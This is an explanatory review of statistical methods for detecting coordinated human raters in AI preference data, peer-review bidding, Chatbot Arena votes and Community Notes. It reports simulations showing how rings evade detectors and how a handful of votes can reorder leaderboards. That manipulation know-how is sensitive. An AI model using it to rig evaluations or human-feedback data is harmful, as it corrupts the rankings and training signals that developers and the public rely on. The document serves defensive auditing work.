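Many pairs share too few items to test. If honest raters agree 65% of the time, a pair needs at least 38 shared comparisons to pass the Bonferroni threshold above, even if it matches on every one. With random assignment, the average pair in the earlier example of 1,000 raters shares fewer than one. More elaborate models can't make up for the missing data. In a set of labelled tweets where the average pair shared about 10, Song and colleagues flagged between 445 and 740 of 1,005 pairs, depending on the model, and cautioned that the estimates may be inaccurate.

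Occasional coordination is hard to detect even with more overlap. Two raters who share answers on 5 of 100 comparisons would have a z-score of only about 0.4.

A flagged pair may also have had no direct contact. *Who's Cheating?*, a study of online exams, notes that its analysis cannot show whether students worked only with each other or had help from a third person. Two raters who bought the same set of answers would look just like two who exchanged messages.

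The ring's own labels also distort the model's estimate of how popular each response is. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer response A, and ten people judge the item. Four belong to a ring and vote for B, and about five of the six honest raters vote for A. B then appears to have about 52% support, although only 20% of honest raters would choose it. A shared vote for B should multiply the odds of copying by 5, but the model multiplies them by less than 2. Leaving out the two raters under test when estimating the item's popularity raises the factor only to 2.5, because the other two ring members are still in the data.

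This feedback can also give a ring high reliability scores. This happened in Song and colleagues' simulations, where a standard model that assumed independence tended to treat frequent colluders as experts. If trusted people labeled some of the items, the auditor would have an estimate of popularity that the ring hasn't influenced.

A large enough ring can determine the consensus. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated workers who all gave the same random label on each task, until they supplied half of all labels. Accuracy fell on every dataset as their number grew. Song and colleagues' method coped with many large rings, but failed when five of ten raters always agreed on the wrong answer. The method starts from the majority vote, and the data fit almost equally well whether the ring or everyone else is right. Song and colleagues expect much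 better results if the method starts by assuming that most raters are dishonest, but an auditor would need a reason to assume that.

*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes further and claims that detecting collusion is impossible without some correct labels. That is too strong, since KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found most of their colluders without any correct labels. The claim does hold when everyone colludes, because raters who always agree could be all honest or all colluding.

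When there are many colluding raters and many honest ones, they may appear as two groups that keep disagreeing. *SERENE* (2024) sends the same task to several workers and looks for this pattern. It detected the presence of collusion more than 98% of the time, but needed further steps to identify the colluding group. Those steps were still 90% to 95% accurate when more than half of the workers were colluding. Persistent disagreement is good evidence of collusion when a task has one correct result, but in preference data the two groups may simply want different things from a chatbot.

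## Searching for unknown groups and measuring their influence

An auditor who suspects a particular team can pool the evidence from all its pairs, but an auditor with no suspects has to decide which groups to test. A pool of 1,000 people contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20. Testing them all at a billion groups a second would take about 10²⁵ years, and even a test that wrongly flagged only one honest group in a million would produce about 3 × 10³⁵ false positives. To avoid testing every group, some researchers search for people who are unusually closely connected, while others pick a small number of candidate groups and measure how much the results change without each group's ratings.

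### Drawing the pool as a graph

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. For preference data, each point is a rater, and the auditor can link any two raters whose excess agreement passes a lenient threshold. The edge density of a group is the share of its possible links that exist. A group of 20 raters with 95 of its 190 possible links has a density of 50%. A dense-subgraph algorithm searches for groups that are much denser than the rest of the graph.

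Many weak links between raters can reveal a ring that tests of single pairs would miss. In the earlier pool, 1,000 raters all judge the same 100 comparisons, and honest pairs agree 65% of the time. Suppose that pairs within a ring of 20 agree 75% of the time. Almost none of them would reach the 89 matches that the Bonferroni correction requires. If the auditor instead links every pair with at least 77 matches, fewer than 1% of honest pairs will be linked, compared with about 70 of the ring's 190 pairs. If links between honest raters were independent, the chance that the pool contained any honest group of 20 with 43 or more links would be below 1%.

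However, links between honest raters are not independent, because raters with similar tastes tend to agree and can form a dense group without any contact. The auditor also has to find the ring's group among all the others, and in tests on conference reviewers, the usual algorithms often returned the wrong one.

### Why a small ring loses to a large honest group

Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, searched for rings in reviewers' bids on papers. In their main graph, an arrow runs from reviewer A to reviewer B if A bid on at least one of B's papers. A group of k reviewers can therefore have up to k(k − 1) arrows.

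The auditor does not know how large a ring is, so an algorithm needs a rule for comparing groups of different sizes. The traditional rule picks the group with the most arrows per member. A rule called optimal quasi-clique subtracts a third of the possible arrows from the actual number and picks the group with the largest surplus. Three invented groups show how both rules can pass over a ring:

| Group | Arrows present | Density | Arrows per member | Surplus over one third |
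|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 9.0 | 60 |
| 30 honest specialists | 435 of 870 | 50% | 14.5 | 145 |
| 100 honest reviewers in a broad field | 1,980 of 9,900 | 20% | 19.8 | −1,320 |

The traditional rule picks the 100 honest reviewers, and the surplus rule picks the 30 specialists. A more thorough search does not solve this. When Jecmen and colleagues ran the surplus rule from more starting points, it often found groups with a larger surplus but less overlap with the true ring.

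They also tested algorithms built to catch fraud. TellTail, which other researchers had used to find fake followers on Twitter, keeps only links that run both ways. It compares the number of links in a group with the number expected if everyone had the same number of links but with random people, then estimates how rare such an excess is. Fraudar, designed to detect fake product reviews, looks for reviewers who bid on the same papers and gives less weight to papers that attract many bids. A version of the surplus rule adapted to conferences counts every bid on a group's papers, whereas the main graph records only whether there was at least one.

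### Planted rings in two sets of bids

One dataset contains real bids from AAMAS 2021, an AI conference, with 596 reviewers and 526 papers. It lacks author names, so Jecmen and colleagues randomly picked three people who had declared a conflict of interest with each paper to stand in as its authors. The other dataset has 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers with their real authors, but its bids are simulated to match the statistics of a large machine learning conference. They assumed that everyone in both datasets was honest.

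Honest reviewers form fully reciprocal groups, in which everyone has bid on a paper by everyone else. The largest had six members in the AAMAS data and nine in the simulated data. Less dense groups are very common, and the AAMAS data contain at least 300,000 groups of ten reviewers with a density of 80% or more. Anyone who flagged a group of ten at that density would have to rule out an enormous number of honest groups.

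The researchers then planted rings of 2 to 34 members by choosing authors at random and adding arrows between them until the ring reached a set density. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of size and density. They scored each algorithm by the overlap between the ring and the group it flagged, which is the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one. If each has ten members and they share five, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

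TellTail did best overall on the main graph. This table shows the smallest ring size at which its average overlap reached 90%:

| Density of the ring | AAMAS bids | Simulated bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 18 | 18 |
| 80% | 22 | 22 |
| 70% | 30 | 28 |
| 60% | Not reached by 34 | Not reached by 34 |

For fully reciprocal rings in the AAMAS data, TellTail's average overlap jumped from 3% with 12 members to 85% with 14. Intermediate averages can be misleading. For a ring of 16 with a density of 90%, the average was 36%, but the results varied about as much as they could, so TellTail must have found nearly the whole ring in about a third of the trials and almost none of it in the others. It returns a group either way, so an auditor would not know which had happened.

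For ten colluders who all bid on each other's papers, the adapted surplus rule achieved the best average overlap, 31%, on the AAMAS data. The leading algorithms on the simulated data reached only about 3%. Neither dataset contains a fully reciprocal honest group of ten, so an auditor who knew how large such honest groups get could have exposed these rings by listing the largest fully reciprocal groups. But a ring could easily defeat this check by leaving out a tenth of the bidding links between its members, because the AAMAS data contain 12 honest groups of ten that are at least as dense as the resulting ring.

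Rings can influence many reviewer assignments without being dense enough to stand out. Jecmen and colleagues assigned three reviewers to each paper using a typical formula, in which a positive bid doubles a reviewer's assignment score for a paper. They report that rings could avoid detection and still get a member assigned to 30% of their papers in the AAMAS data and 24% in the simulated data. At least one paper was reviewed by another colluder for 54% of colluders in the AAMAS data and 35% in the simulated data.

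"Avoid detection" overstates the AAMAS result, because the best algorithm still had an average overlap of 53% with the ring behind the 30% and 54% figures. That ring had 16 members, who placed 80% of the possible bids on one another's papers. A ring of 14 with the same bidding density in the simulated data is a clearer example. No algorithm in the main comparison had an average overlap above 6% with it, yet its members were assigned to review 22% of the ring's papers, and 35% of them benefited.

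### Honest specialists and many small rings

A ring of randomly chosen authors is unrealistic, because people who collude usually work on similar topics. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference where colluders had plausible reasons to bid on each other's papers. AI agents played 140 reviewers, based on the profiles of real researchers, and bid on 100 invented papers. In one version, 18 of the reviewers colluded in eight rings of two or three people with matching expertise.

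An algorithm based on the number of arrows per member flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers, including 16 of the 18 colluders. Picking 89 people at random would have caught about 11. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same algorithm on a version of the conference where everyone was honest, it flagged 17 of the same 18 people. The algorithm was detecting reviewers in well-connected fields, and their collusion made almost no difference to whether it flagged them.

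TellTail did better when it used only the strongest bids. It then flagged about four people on average, of whom about three were colluders, and its output included at least one complete ring. But it still missed about 15 of the 18 colluders. These results come from a single simulated conference, and real reviewers may bid differently from AI agents.

Part of the difficulty is that each of these algorithms returns one group, while the colluders belonged to eight. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which is mainly about how colluders evade detection, therefore gives each reviewer a separate score based on the links among that reviewer's neighbours. An auditor of raters could do the same, or remove each suspicious group from the graph and search again. Neither approach distinguishes a ring from honest specialists, so it helps to check what effect a group's ratings have.

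### Removing a group's reviews

In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove a suspected group's reviews, recompute the results and compare the change with the effect of removing random groups of the same size. The method has three measures and is based on a type of auction in which each bidder pays according to how much their presence costs the others.

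The promotion measure is the share of accepted papers written by group members, minus that share after the group's reviews are removed. Suppose a conference accepts 859 papers, including 12 by the group, and only 7 of those 12 would be accepted without the group's reviews. If papers from outside the group fill the other five places, the measure is 5/859, or about 0.6 percentage points.

The suppression measure adds up how much average scores rise on papers by authors outside the group when the group's reviews are removed. If a group member gives one of these papers a 3 and two reviewers outside the group each give it a 6, removing the 3 raises the paper's average from 5 to 6 and adds 1 to the total.

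The variance measure, which involves no removal, calculates the variance of the scores each of the group's papers received and averages it over those papers. A paper with scores of 9, 4 and 4 has a high variance, which could mean that a friend gave the 9 and two honest strangers gave the 4s.

To see whether a group's result is unusual, the researchers draw T random groups of the same size and calculate

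p = (1 + number of random groups that score at least as high) / (T + 1).

The p-value of this permutation test is the share of groups, including the suspected one, that score at least as high as the suspected group. The test requires no formula for how scores vary, because the random groups show how much they vary.

### What the three measures caught

The researchers tested the method on two datasets. The ICLR 2021 data contain 10,022 real reviews of 2,594 papers but do not show who wrote each review, so the researchers treated each paper as a reviewer too and assigned the reviews at random. The smaller dataset, DPR, records who reviewed what in an experiment where 136 volunteers reviewed 172 submissions.

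They planted rings that each used one of seven strategies. In the most aggressive, members gave each other's papers 80% to 100% of the maximum score and everyone else's 30% to 40%. Other rings only promoted their own papers, only marked down competitors, shifted scores by a tenth or a fifth of the maximum, cheated on a random half of their reviews, or targeted papers near the acceptance threshold.

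| Measure | Ring size for reliable detection, ICLR | Ring size for reliable detection, DPR | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | About 50 | About 40 for most strategies | Small score shifts and pure suppression in DPR |
| Suppression | About 20 when the ring marks down outsiders | From about 10 for many strategies | Rings that only promote their own papers |
| Variance | 80 or more, for blatant promotion | Never | All subtle strategies |
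| All three together | About 20 | About 25 for most strategies | Small rings |

The promotion measure sometimes catches rings that only mark down competitors, because lower scores for outsiders help the ring's own papers get accepted. The variance measure fails in DPR because the pool is so small that a ring can supply most of the reviews of its own papers. The members' scores then agree, and there are few honest scores to compare them with.

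These sizes depend on how the simulated rings got their papers. Rabinovitz and colleagues made a member 2.5 times as likely as chance to receive another member's paper. For a ring of 20 in the ICLR data, this raises the probability from 0.8% to 1.9%. If that applies to each review, only one or two of the ring's roughly 77 reviews would be of a member's paper, so the ring had little chance to promote its members' work. Rings that bid effectively would review more of their members' papers and might be detectable at smaller sizes.

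Members of a ring that tries to lower other people's scores give a harsh score in almost every review they write, so the ring is easy to detect. However, a group of honest but strict reviewers would look much the same. The auditor could first subtract each reviewer's usual severity, but this would also hide a ring whose members were harsh to everyone outside it.

Detection gets easier as a ring grows, then collapses once the ring reaches about half the pool. By then, the random groups used for comparison are also about half colluders, so the ring no longer stands out. Detection also collapsed when the researchers planted ten rings of 150 in the ICLR data, which could include up to 1,500 of the 2,594 reviewers. In DPR, the suppression measure began to fall earlier, when the ring reached about 55 of the 136 reviewers, because fewer outsiders' papers were left for the ring to mark down.

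Each measure wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest groups in the ICLR simulations. If an auditor acts on a flag from any of the three, the combined false-positive rate could be up to 3%.

### Searching 79 clusters

The method requires candidate groups, which Rabinovitz and colleagues find by assuming that colluders share a field or an employer. They use a language model to turn each reviewer's research keywords and institutional email domains into a list of numbers, so that similar reviewers have similar lists. They then divide the reviewers into as many clusters as the square root of the number of reviewers, rounded down, which gives 79 clusters for the 6,385 people in this part of the study.

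For each measure, the program starts with the ten most suspicious clusters. At each step, it adds or removes the one person whose change most raises a cluster's score, after subtracting a penalty for size. It stops when no change raises this penalized score enough, and keeps the best group for each measure. The researchers combine the three groups in several ways, including a broad list of everyone who appears in any of them and a narrow list of those who appear in at least two.

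To test the search, they planted aggressive rings of 2 to 150 people. The broad list caught about 80% of the colluders, and for large rings about 55% of the people on it were colluders. That share was much lower for small rings because the list still contained about 150 people, so a ring of 20 could make up at most 13% of it. For large rings, more than 90% of the people on the narrow list were colluders, but it caught only about a fifth of the ring. With several rings at once, success depended mostly on the size of the largest one. Splitting 150 colluders into rings of fewer than 50 made the narrow list miss more of them.

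The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers drew each ring from a cluster and its neighbours, then shifted the reviewers' positions only slightly before searching. A real ring of people from different fields, or with false profiles, might not fall into any cluster.

### Controlling false positives in the search

With 200 random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The researchers use a threshold of 0.01, so a group passes only if at most one of the 200 random groups scores at least as high. This threshold is reasonable for a single suspected group, but testing 79 honest clusters separately would produce at least one false positive about 55% of the time if the tests were independent. A Bonferroni correction that kept the overall risk at 1% would require a p-value below 0.00013, which is possible only with at least about 7,900 random groups.

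Rabinovitz and colleagues use a different correction. In each of 200 rounds, they draw 79 random groups of the same size as the suspected one and keep only the highest score. To get the p-value, they count the rounds whose highest score is at least as high as the suspected group's, add 1, and divide by 201. Using the highest of 79 scores corrects for the 79 chances the search had to find something. The group must also pass on at least two of the three measures.

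This correction covers the choice among clusters but not the improvements made afterwards. At each of many steps, the program can choose from more than a thousand people in the cluster and its neighbours. The random groups get no such improvement, so an honest group that the program has built to score highly can beat them. When the researchers ran the whole search on the ICLR data without a planted ring, it found no significant group. That is reassuring, but it does not establish the strict guarantee they claim.

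An auditor could get a more reliable p-value by searching for groups in half of the items and running the permutation test on the other half, whose ratings played no part in choosing the groups. If the search produced ten candidate groups, the auditor would need to correct for only ten tests. Small rings would be harder to find, because each half contains fewer ratings.

### Are random groups a fair comparison?

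A permutation test checks whether a group differs from groups picked at random, and groups of honest specialists often do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters have medical training and choose the more cautious response 70% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. Twenty honest medical raters with 300 labels each would choose the cautious response about 4,200 times out of 6,000. A random group of 20 would include about two medical raters and choose it about 3,120 times. The specialists would almost certainly choose it more often than all 200 random groups and get the lowest possible p-value.

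The ICLR experiments could not reveal this problem because review assignments were random and, in the search experiments, the researchers also matched reviewers to author profiles at random. An honest cluster of people in the same field therefore had no shared standards or tastes in the simulated data. The low false-positive rate applies to honest clusters that behave like random groups, so it can't be used to estimate how often the test would flag a real research community.

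A fairer test would draw the comparison groups from raters similar to the suspects. In the example, the auditor would compare the 20 suspects with groups of 20 drawn from the other 80 medical raters. For a preference dataset, the comparison groups should also match the suspects in language, task type and number of labels. This comparison is impossible if a vendor's entire team is colluding and nobody else does the same work, because there are no similar raters to compare the team with.

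### Removing raters from preference data

The simplest case is a dataset that compares the responses of named AI models. *Users as Annotators* (2025), for example, describes a system in which users choose between responses from two known models and the developer tracks each user's choices over time. A detection method can then treat the model that produced a response as it would treat a paper's author.

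Suppose model A wins 5,300 of 10,000 comparisons with model B. In the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead is ln(5,300/4,700), or 0.120. A suspected group cast 600 of the votes and chose A in 480 of them. Without the group, A wins 4,820 of 9,400 comparisons and its lead falls to 0.051. Removing 600 random votes would typically change the lead by about 0.005, so the group's influence is far outside the normal range. Random groups of real raters would vary more than random votes, because all of one person's votes reflect that person's tastes. The auditor should therefore compare the suspected group with random groups of whole raters that have the same number of people and the same total number of votes.

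Not all three conference measures apply to preference data. A vote for A over B helps one model and hurts the other by the same amount, so promotion and suppression become a single measure when there are only two models. The variance measure requires several votes on the same comparison, which many preference datasets lack.

When the responses have no named source, the auditor can use a small test set about the suspected target to describe who or what benefits. For a ring that promotes a brand, the set could contain pairs in which trusted people prefer a neutral answer to one that praises the brand. The auditor would train the reward model with and without the group's labels and measure how much more it favours the promotional answers when those labels are included.

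Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of a group's influence. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF before training reward models. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses for one model, while a larger model required 33%. Accuracy did not fall in step with the gap. A ring that supplies 2% of the labels could teach a model to favour a brand while hardly changing overall accuracy or the average score gap.

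Retraining takes a lot of compute. Comparing one suspected group with 200 random groups requires 201 training runs, each leaving out one group, and using 79 random groups in each round would raise the total to about 15,800. Results also vary with training's random starting point, so each comparison may need several runs. *Aligning to Illusions* used five runs for one model and three for the other.

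### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions offer a cheaper estimate. They predict how a model's error on a test set would change if one training label had slightly more weight:

influence of label i = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here g is the rate at which the error on the test set changes with the model's parameters, and gᵢ is the same rate for the error on label i. H is the curvature of the training error around the finished model, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive value means the label makes the model worse on the test set. The auditor estimates a group's influence by adding up the values for all its labels.

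Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this method to find biased labels. They changed 6.6% of the labels in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF to favour longer responses. When they measured influence on a test set in which the better response was short, a biased label had a higher influence score than an unbiased one 80% of the time. For labels changed to favour flattering or overly agreeable responses, the figure was 71%. In the original data, people who checked the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels.

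The test set can be small, which helps when trusted judgments are scarce. Min and colleagues found that 50 examples were enough, and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses 100 to estimate the influence of labels on short summaries. But the examples have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took their test set from a different dataset, the figure for length bias fell from 80% to 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

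Most of the computation happens at the start. For 100,000 labels, the researchers needed about 11 hours to process the data and then 92 seconds to calculate the influence scores. After that, testing another group only requires adding up numbers, so an auditor could compare a suspected group with thousands of random ones.

Pooling a team's influence scores could expose a ring that tests of agreement would miss. For example, a team of 20 raters might give 300 labels each and slant only 5% of them. In the earlier example with random assignment, such a team's agreement was well within normal variation. If influence scores separate slanted labels from honest ones as well as they did for flattery, and the scores for both follow bell curves of equal width, one member's average score would be only 0.7 standard errors above normal, but the whole team's would be 3 above. That would be good evidence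 against a team the auditor already suspected, but not enough against one picked out as the most suspicious of 79 clusters.

This calculation also assumes that the auditor has guessed the ring's target and that honest teams have the same average influence. Honest medical raters could have a strong influence on a test set about cautious answers, so the auditor still needs matched comparison groups. Influence functions are designed for small changes in the weight of single labels, so they may be inaccurate when used to estimate the effect of removing thousands of labels that reinforce one another. An auditor could use them to choose a few groups, then retrain the reward model without each one in turn to check the estimates.

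If the auditor doesn't know a group's target, they can look for it in half of the group's labels. They would train a model with and without those labels to see which kinds of response gain most from them. They would then test that pattern on the group's other labels and compare it with the influence of similar raters. The group might turn out to favour a product, a political position or simply long answers.

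Removing raters will reveal little about those who collude only to save effort. If they share one set of random answers, their labels push the reward model in no consistent direction, so removing them may not change any outcome the auditor measures. Such a ring should be easier to find in a graph of agreement, because its members copy one another on many items. The members of a ring with a narrow agenda may agree too rarely to form a dense group in the graph, but their influence on the target can still be measurable.

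## Evidence from chatbot leaderboards and Community Notes

Researchers have measured what coordinated raters could do to two large public rating systems. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. Community Notes uses volunteers' ratings to decide which corrections the social network X displays under misleading posts. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because researchers rarely know which real accounts are coordinating.

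### How many votes move a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Arena ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes. Its raters make the same judgment as those who label a preference dataset, but they are volunteers from the general public. Arena invites them to cast as many votes as they like (*FAQ*).

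A high rank is good advertising for a developer, and outsiders can bet on the result. Struct's *will meta have the top ai model on september 30* shows a prediction market on which company would lead the ranking on 30 September 2025, with 502 traders and about $135,000 in trades.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, calculated how few votes would need to be reversed or added to put a different model in first place. They tested changes of up to 5% of each dataset.

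| Dataset | Votes | Reversed votes needed | Added votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, images | 29,849 | 25 | More than 5% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 12 | More than 5% |
| MT-Bench, labelled by experts | 3,355 | 46 | More than 5% |

These are the most damaging votes that an algorithm with access to all the data could find, and random changes hardly affected the overall rankings. The numbers for the text leaderboard are tiny because its top two models were almost tied. No screen could pick out nine dishonest votes among 57,000, so the better protection is to report near ties as ties. When the researchers counted a change in rank only if the two models' margins of error did not overlap, changing the ranking took 13 times as many votes on average.

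Moving a model past a rival with a clear lead takes more votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated adding dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real Arena votes. Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes, and the hardest took 3,125. Lifting the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places took 381, because models near the bottom had fewer existing votes to outweigh.

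The dishonest voters needed 696 votes to raise the second-placed model to first, but they had to submit about 45,000 prompts because the site chooses which models answer and the one they favoured seldom appeared. An operator who also keeps records of prompts without votes therefore has more evidence of collusion than the votes alone provide.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, 20,000 votes raised models by about ten places. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports substantial changes in rank when dishonest votes made up 10% of the data.

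All three simulations assumed that dishonest voters could usually recognise the models without seeing their names, and that the site accepted their votes. The second assumption is plausible, because an automated vote got past the live site's bot checks in the 2024 study. Arena's operators, who helped develop defences for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation*, stated in that paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, though they may have missed some.

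### Testing voters one at a time

The operators described a test for unusual voters in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Each time someone votes, the test looks up earlier votes on the same two models and calculates a p-value, the share of those votes that favoured the second model at least as strongly. It combines the p-values of a voter's first j votes into

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pⱼ).

Unusual votes have small p-values, so they push M up. The test flags the voter if M exceeds a threshold that grows with j. It runs at five random points in the first 100 votes, so nobody can prepare for a check.

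The researchers evaluated the test on 25 accounts with repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal accounts with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, the test caught 13 of the 25 anomalous accounts (52% power) and flagged one normal account (a 4% false-positive rate). The paper's text gives a true-positive rate of 90%, but that figure is close to the share of flags that were correct (13 of 14). If only 1% of voters were anomalous, about 12% of flags would be correct. The false-positive rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single flagged account. The anomalous accounts were not a colluding group, so the result may not apply to voters who are trying to influence the rankings.

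The formula has two weaknesses when each vote picks one of the models. A vote for the model listed first always gets a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to M, even if that model almost always loses. The test is also far too lenient towards votes for the second model. If that model has won 20% of its past contests with the first, someone who picks it every time is not flagged until the 15th vote, although an honest voter would pick it 15 times in a row only about once in 30 billion tries. If it has won more than 37% of them, no number of votes for it will trigger a flag. The method for combining p-values assumes that they can take any value between 0 and 1, but here they take only two. An auditor would do better to compare how often a voter and the public pick each model, checking for differences in either direction. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature,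 adopted the original test.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* proposes a likelihood test instead. The operator calculates how probable a voter's whole record would be for someone with the public's average preferences, simulates many such people, and flags the voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are as improbable. The false-positive rate is 1% only if honest voters share the same preferences, and someone who asks only about programming may honestly prefer different models. Even if the rate were 1%, the test would have flagged about 900 honest people among the 90,051 users that Arena had by January 2024.

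In simulations, the likelihood test caught voters who favoured one model and otherwise chose at random, but failed to catch those whose other votes followed the public ranking. The researchers then tried publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that the votes of anyone who copied it would differ from honest votes. Larger alterations improved detection but made the published ranking less accurate.

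Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- One rule ignored a voter's next 200 votes after 100 identical verdicts in a row. It removed about 80% of the ranking gain from the crudest voters, who gave the same verdict whenever their model was absent.
- The likelihood test detected several kinds of dishonest voter. But when about a fifth of one kind's votes were ordinary ones, its detection rate fell to 20%, while the ranking gain shrank by less than 15%. Another kind was hard to detect even without any disguise.
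- A filter discarded individual votes against a model that past results strongly favoured. At the strictest setting, where the favourite had at least a 70% chance of winning, the most effective strategy still gained seven places, compared with about ten for the best one without the filter.

The filter also distorts honest data. If honest voters prefer one model to another 75% of the time, the strictest setting discards the other 25% of their votes, and the preferred model then appears to win every time.

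None of these methods checks whether voters are acting together, and most voters cast too few votes to be tested individually. Arena's early data contained about 2.7 conversations per user. Suppose 100 accounts each cast three votes in contests involving a model that the public picks half the time. An honest voter has a one in eight chance of picking it all three times, so an account that did so would not stand out. But if the 100 accounts together picked it 195 times out of 300, the result would be more than five standard deviations above the expected 150. The operator would need to group those accounts using something unrelated to their votes, such as a shared network.

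The comparison with the public can also go out of date. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that people's standards for chatbots have risen, so a test that compares new voters' choices with votes from a year earlier could flag honest newcomers. Comparing them with votes from the same weeks would be fairer.

Outsiders cannot run these tests on the Arena votes used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) because the data does not include voter identities. In its outdated *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena named attacks with many fake accounts as a concern and announced plans for statistical defences and optional logins. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), does not mention screening voters. In it, Arena promises that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the released data, but without voter identities, auditors can only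 check that the ranking was calculated correctly.

### How Community Notes rewards agreement across camps

On X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple average would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X instead uses matrix factorization, a method that explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note:

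predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings alone. It starts with rough values for all these numbers and adjusts them until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. Raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X repeats the calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. The main requirements for publishing a note are a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

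Here is how the method treats two invented notes that are equally popular overall. Eighty raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally generous, and the overall average is 0.17, as in X's real data. Each note gets 80 "helpful" ratings and 20 "not helpful" ones:

| | Helpful ratings from the larger camp | Helpful ratings from the smaller camp | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Published |
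|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.63 | 0 | Yes |
| Second note | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.33 | 0.5 | No |

For the second note, the formula predicts 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. The formula attributes much of the note's support to shared viewpoint and counts only the rest as helpfulness.

The real algorithm also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. The first note would therefore need at least 16 real ratings at the same level of support before X published it.

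A ring from a single camp would find it hard to get a note published this way. Blocking a note is easier, because the ring only has to prevent agreement between the camps.

### A simulated ring that blocks one side's notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published code on artificial ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025). Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with activity levels and a mix of verdicts that matched X's. Colluding raters rated most notes honestly, but swapped "helpful" and "not helpful" when a note was helpful and leaned towards the side they were targeting.

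Once the ring made up about 5% of raters, the targeted side began to lose more of its helpful notes than the other side did. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the targeted side's helpful notes, while the other side's were unaffected. A smaller ring was enough when the population was more polarised or when people mostly rated notes from one side. The share of raters needed to block 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%.

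Damage on this scale does not prove collusion. In another simulation, dishonest raters acted independently, each marking down any note they thought helpful. The system broke down for both sides when these raters made up only about 12% of the pool. Even without dishonest raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the baseline simulation.

The simulation assigned notes to raters at random, whereas people on X choose what to rate. A fifth of X's raters would be more than 200,000 people, but a much smaller ring could supply a fifth of the ratings on a few notes. The simulation does not show whether such a ring could block those notes.

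A ring that targets one side does leave a sign in publication rates. The algorithm published about 1% of the targeted side's notes, down from about 20%, while the other side's share rose slightly. A much smaller drop would be noticeable on a busy platform. If each side proposed 1,000 notes a month and one side's published notes fell from 200 to 150 while the other's stayed at 200, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 300 comparisons.

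An investigator would still have to rule out other causes, such as a run of weak notes from one side. Across X, the share of notes published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, and stricter publication rules could cause such a fall without any ring. Comparing the two sides helps, because a change in the rules should affect both. But the investigator has to know which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint become less accurate during an attack. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend classifying the notes by an independent method.

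### What X's safeguards achieve

X filters out ratings from anyone who agrees with the algorithm's verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, the filter caught nearly all the dishonest raters when there were few of them, but failed once there were enough to change the verdicts. When the dishonest raters targeted one side, most of the people the filter removed were honest. Truong and colleagues blame the filter's failure for the system's breakdown, but error rates hardly changed when they switched it off, so the filter offered little protection even when it was removing most of the dishonest raters.

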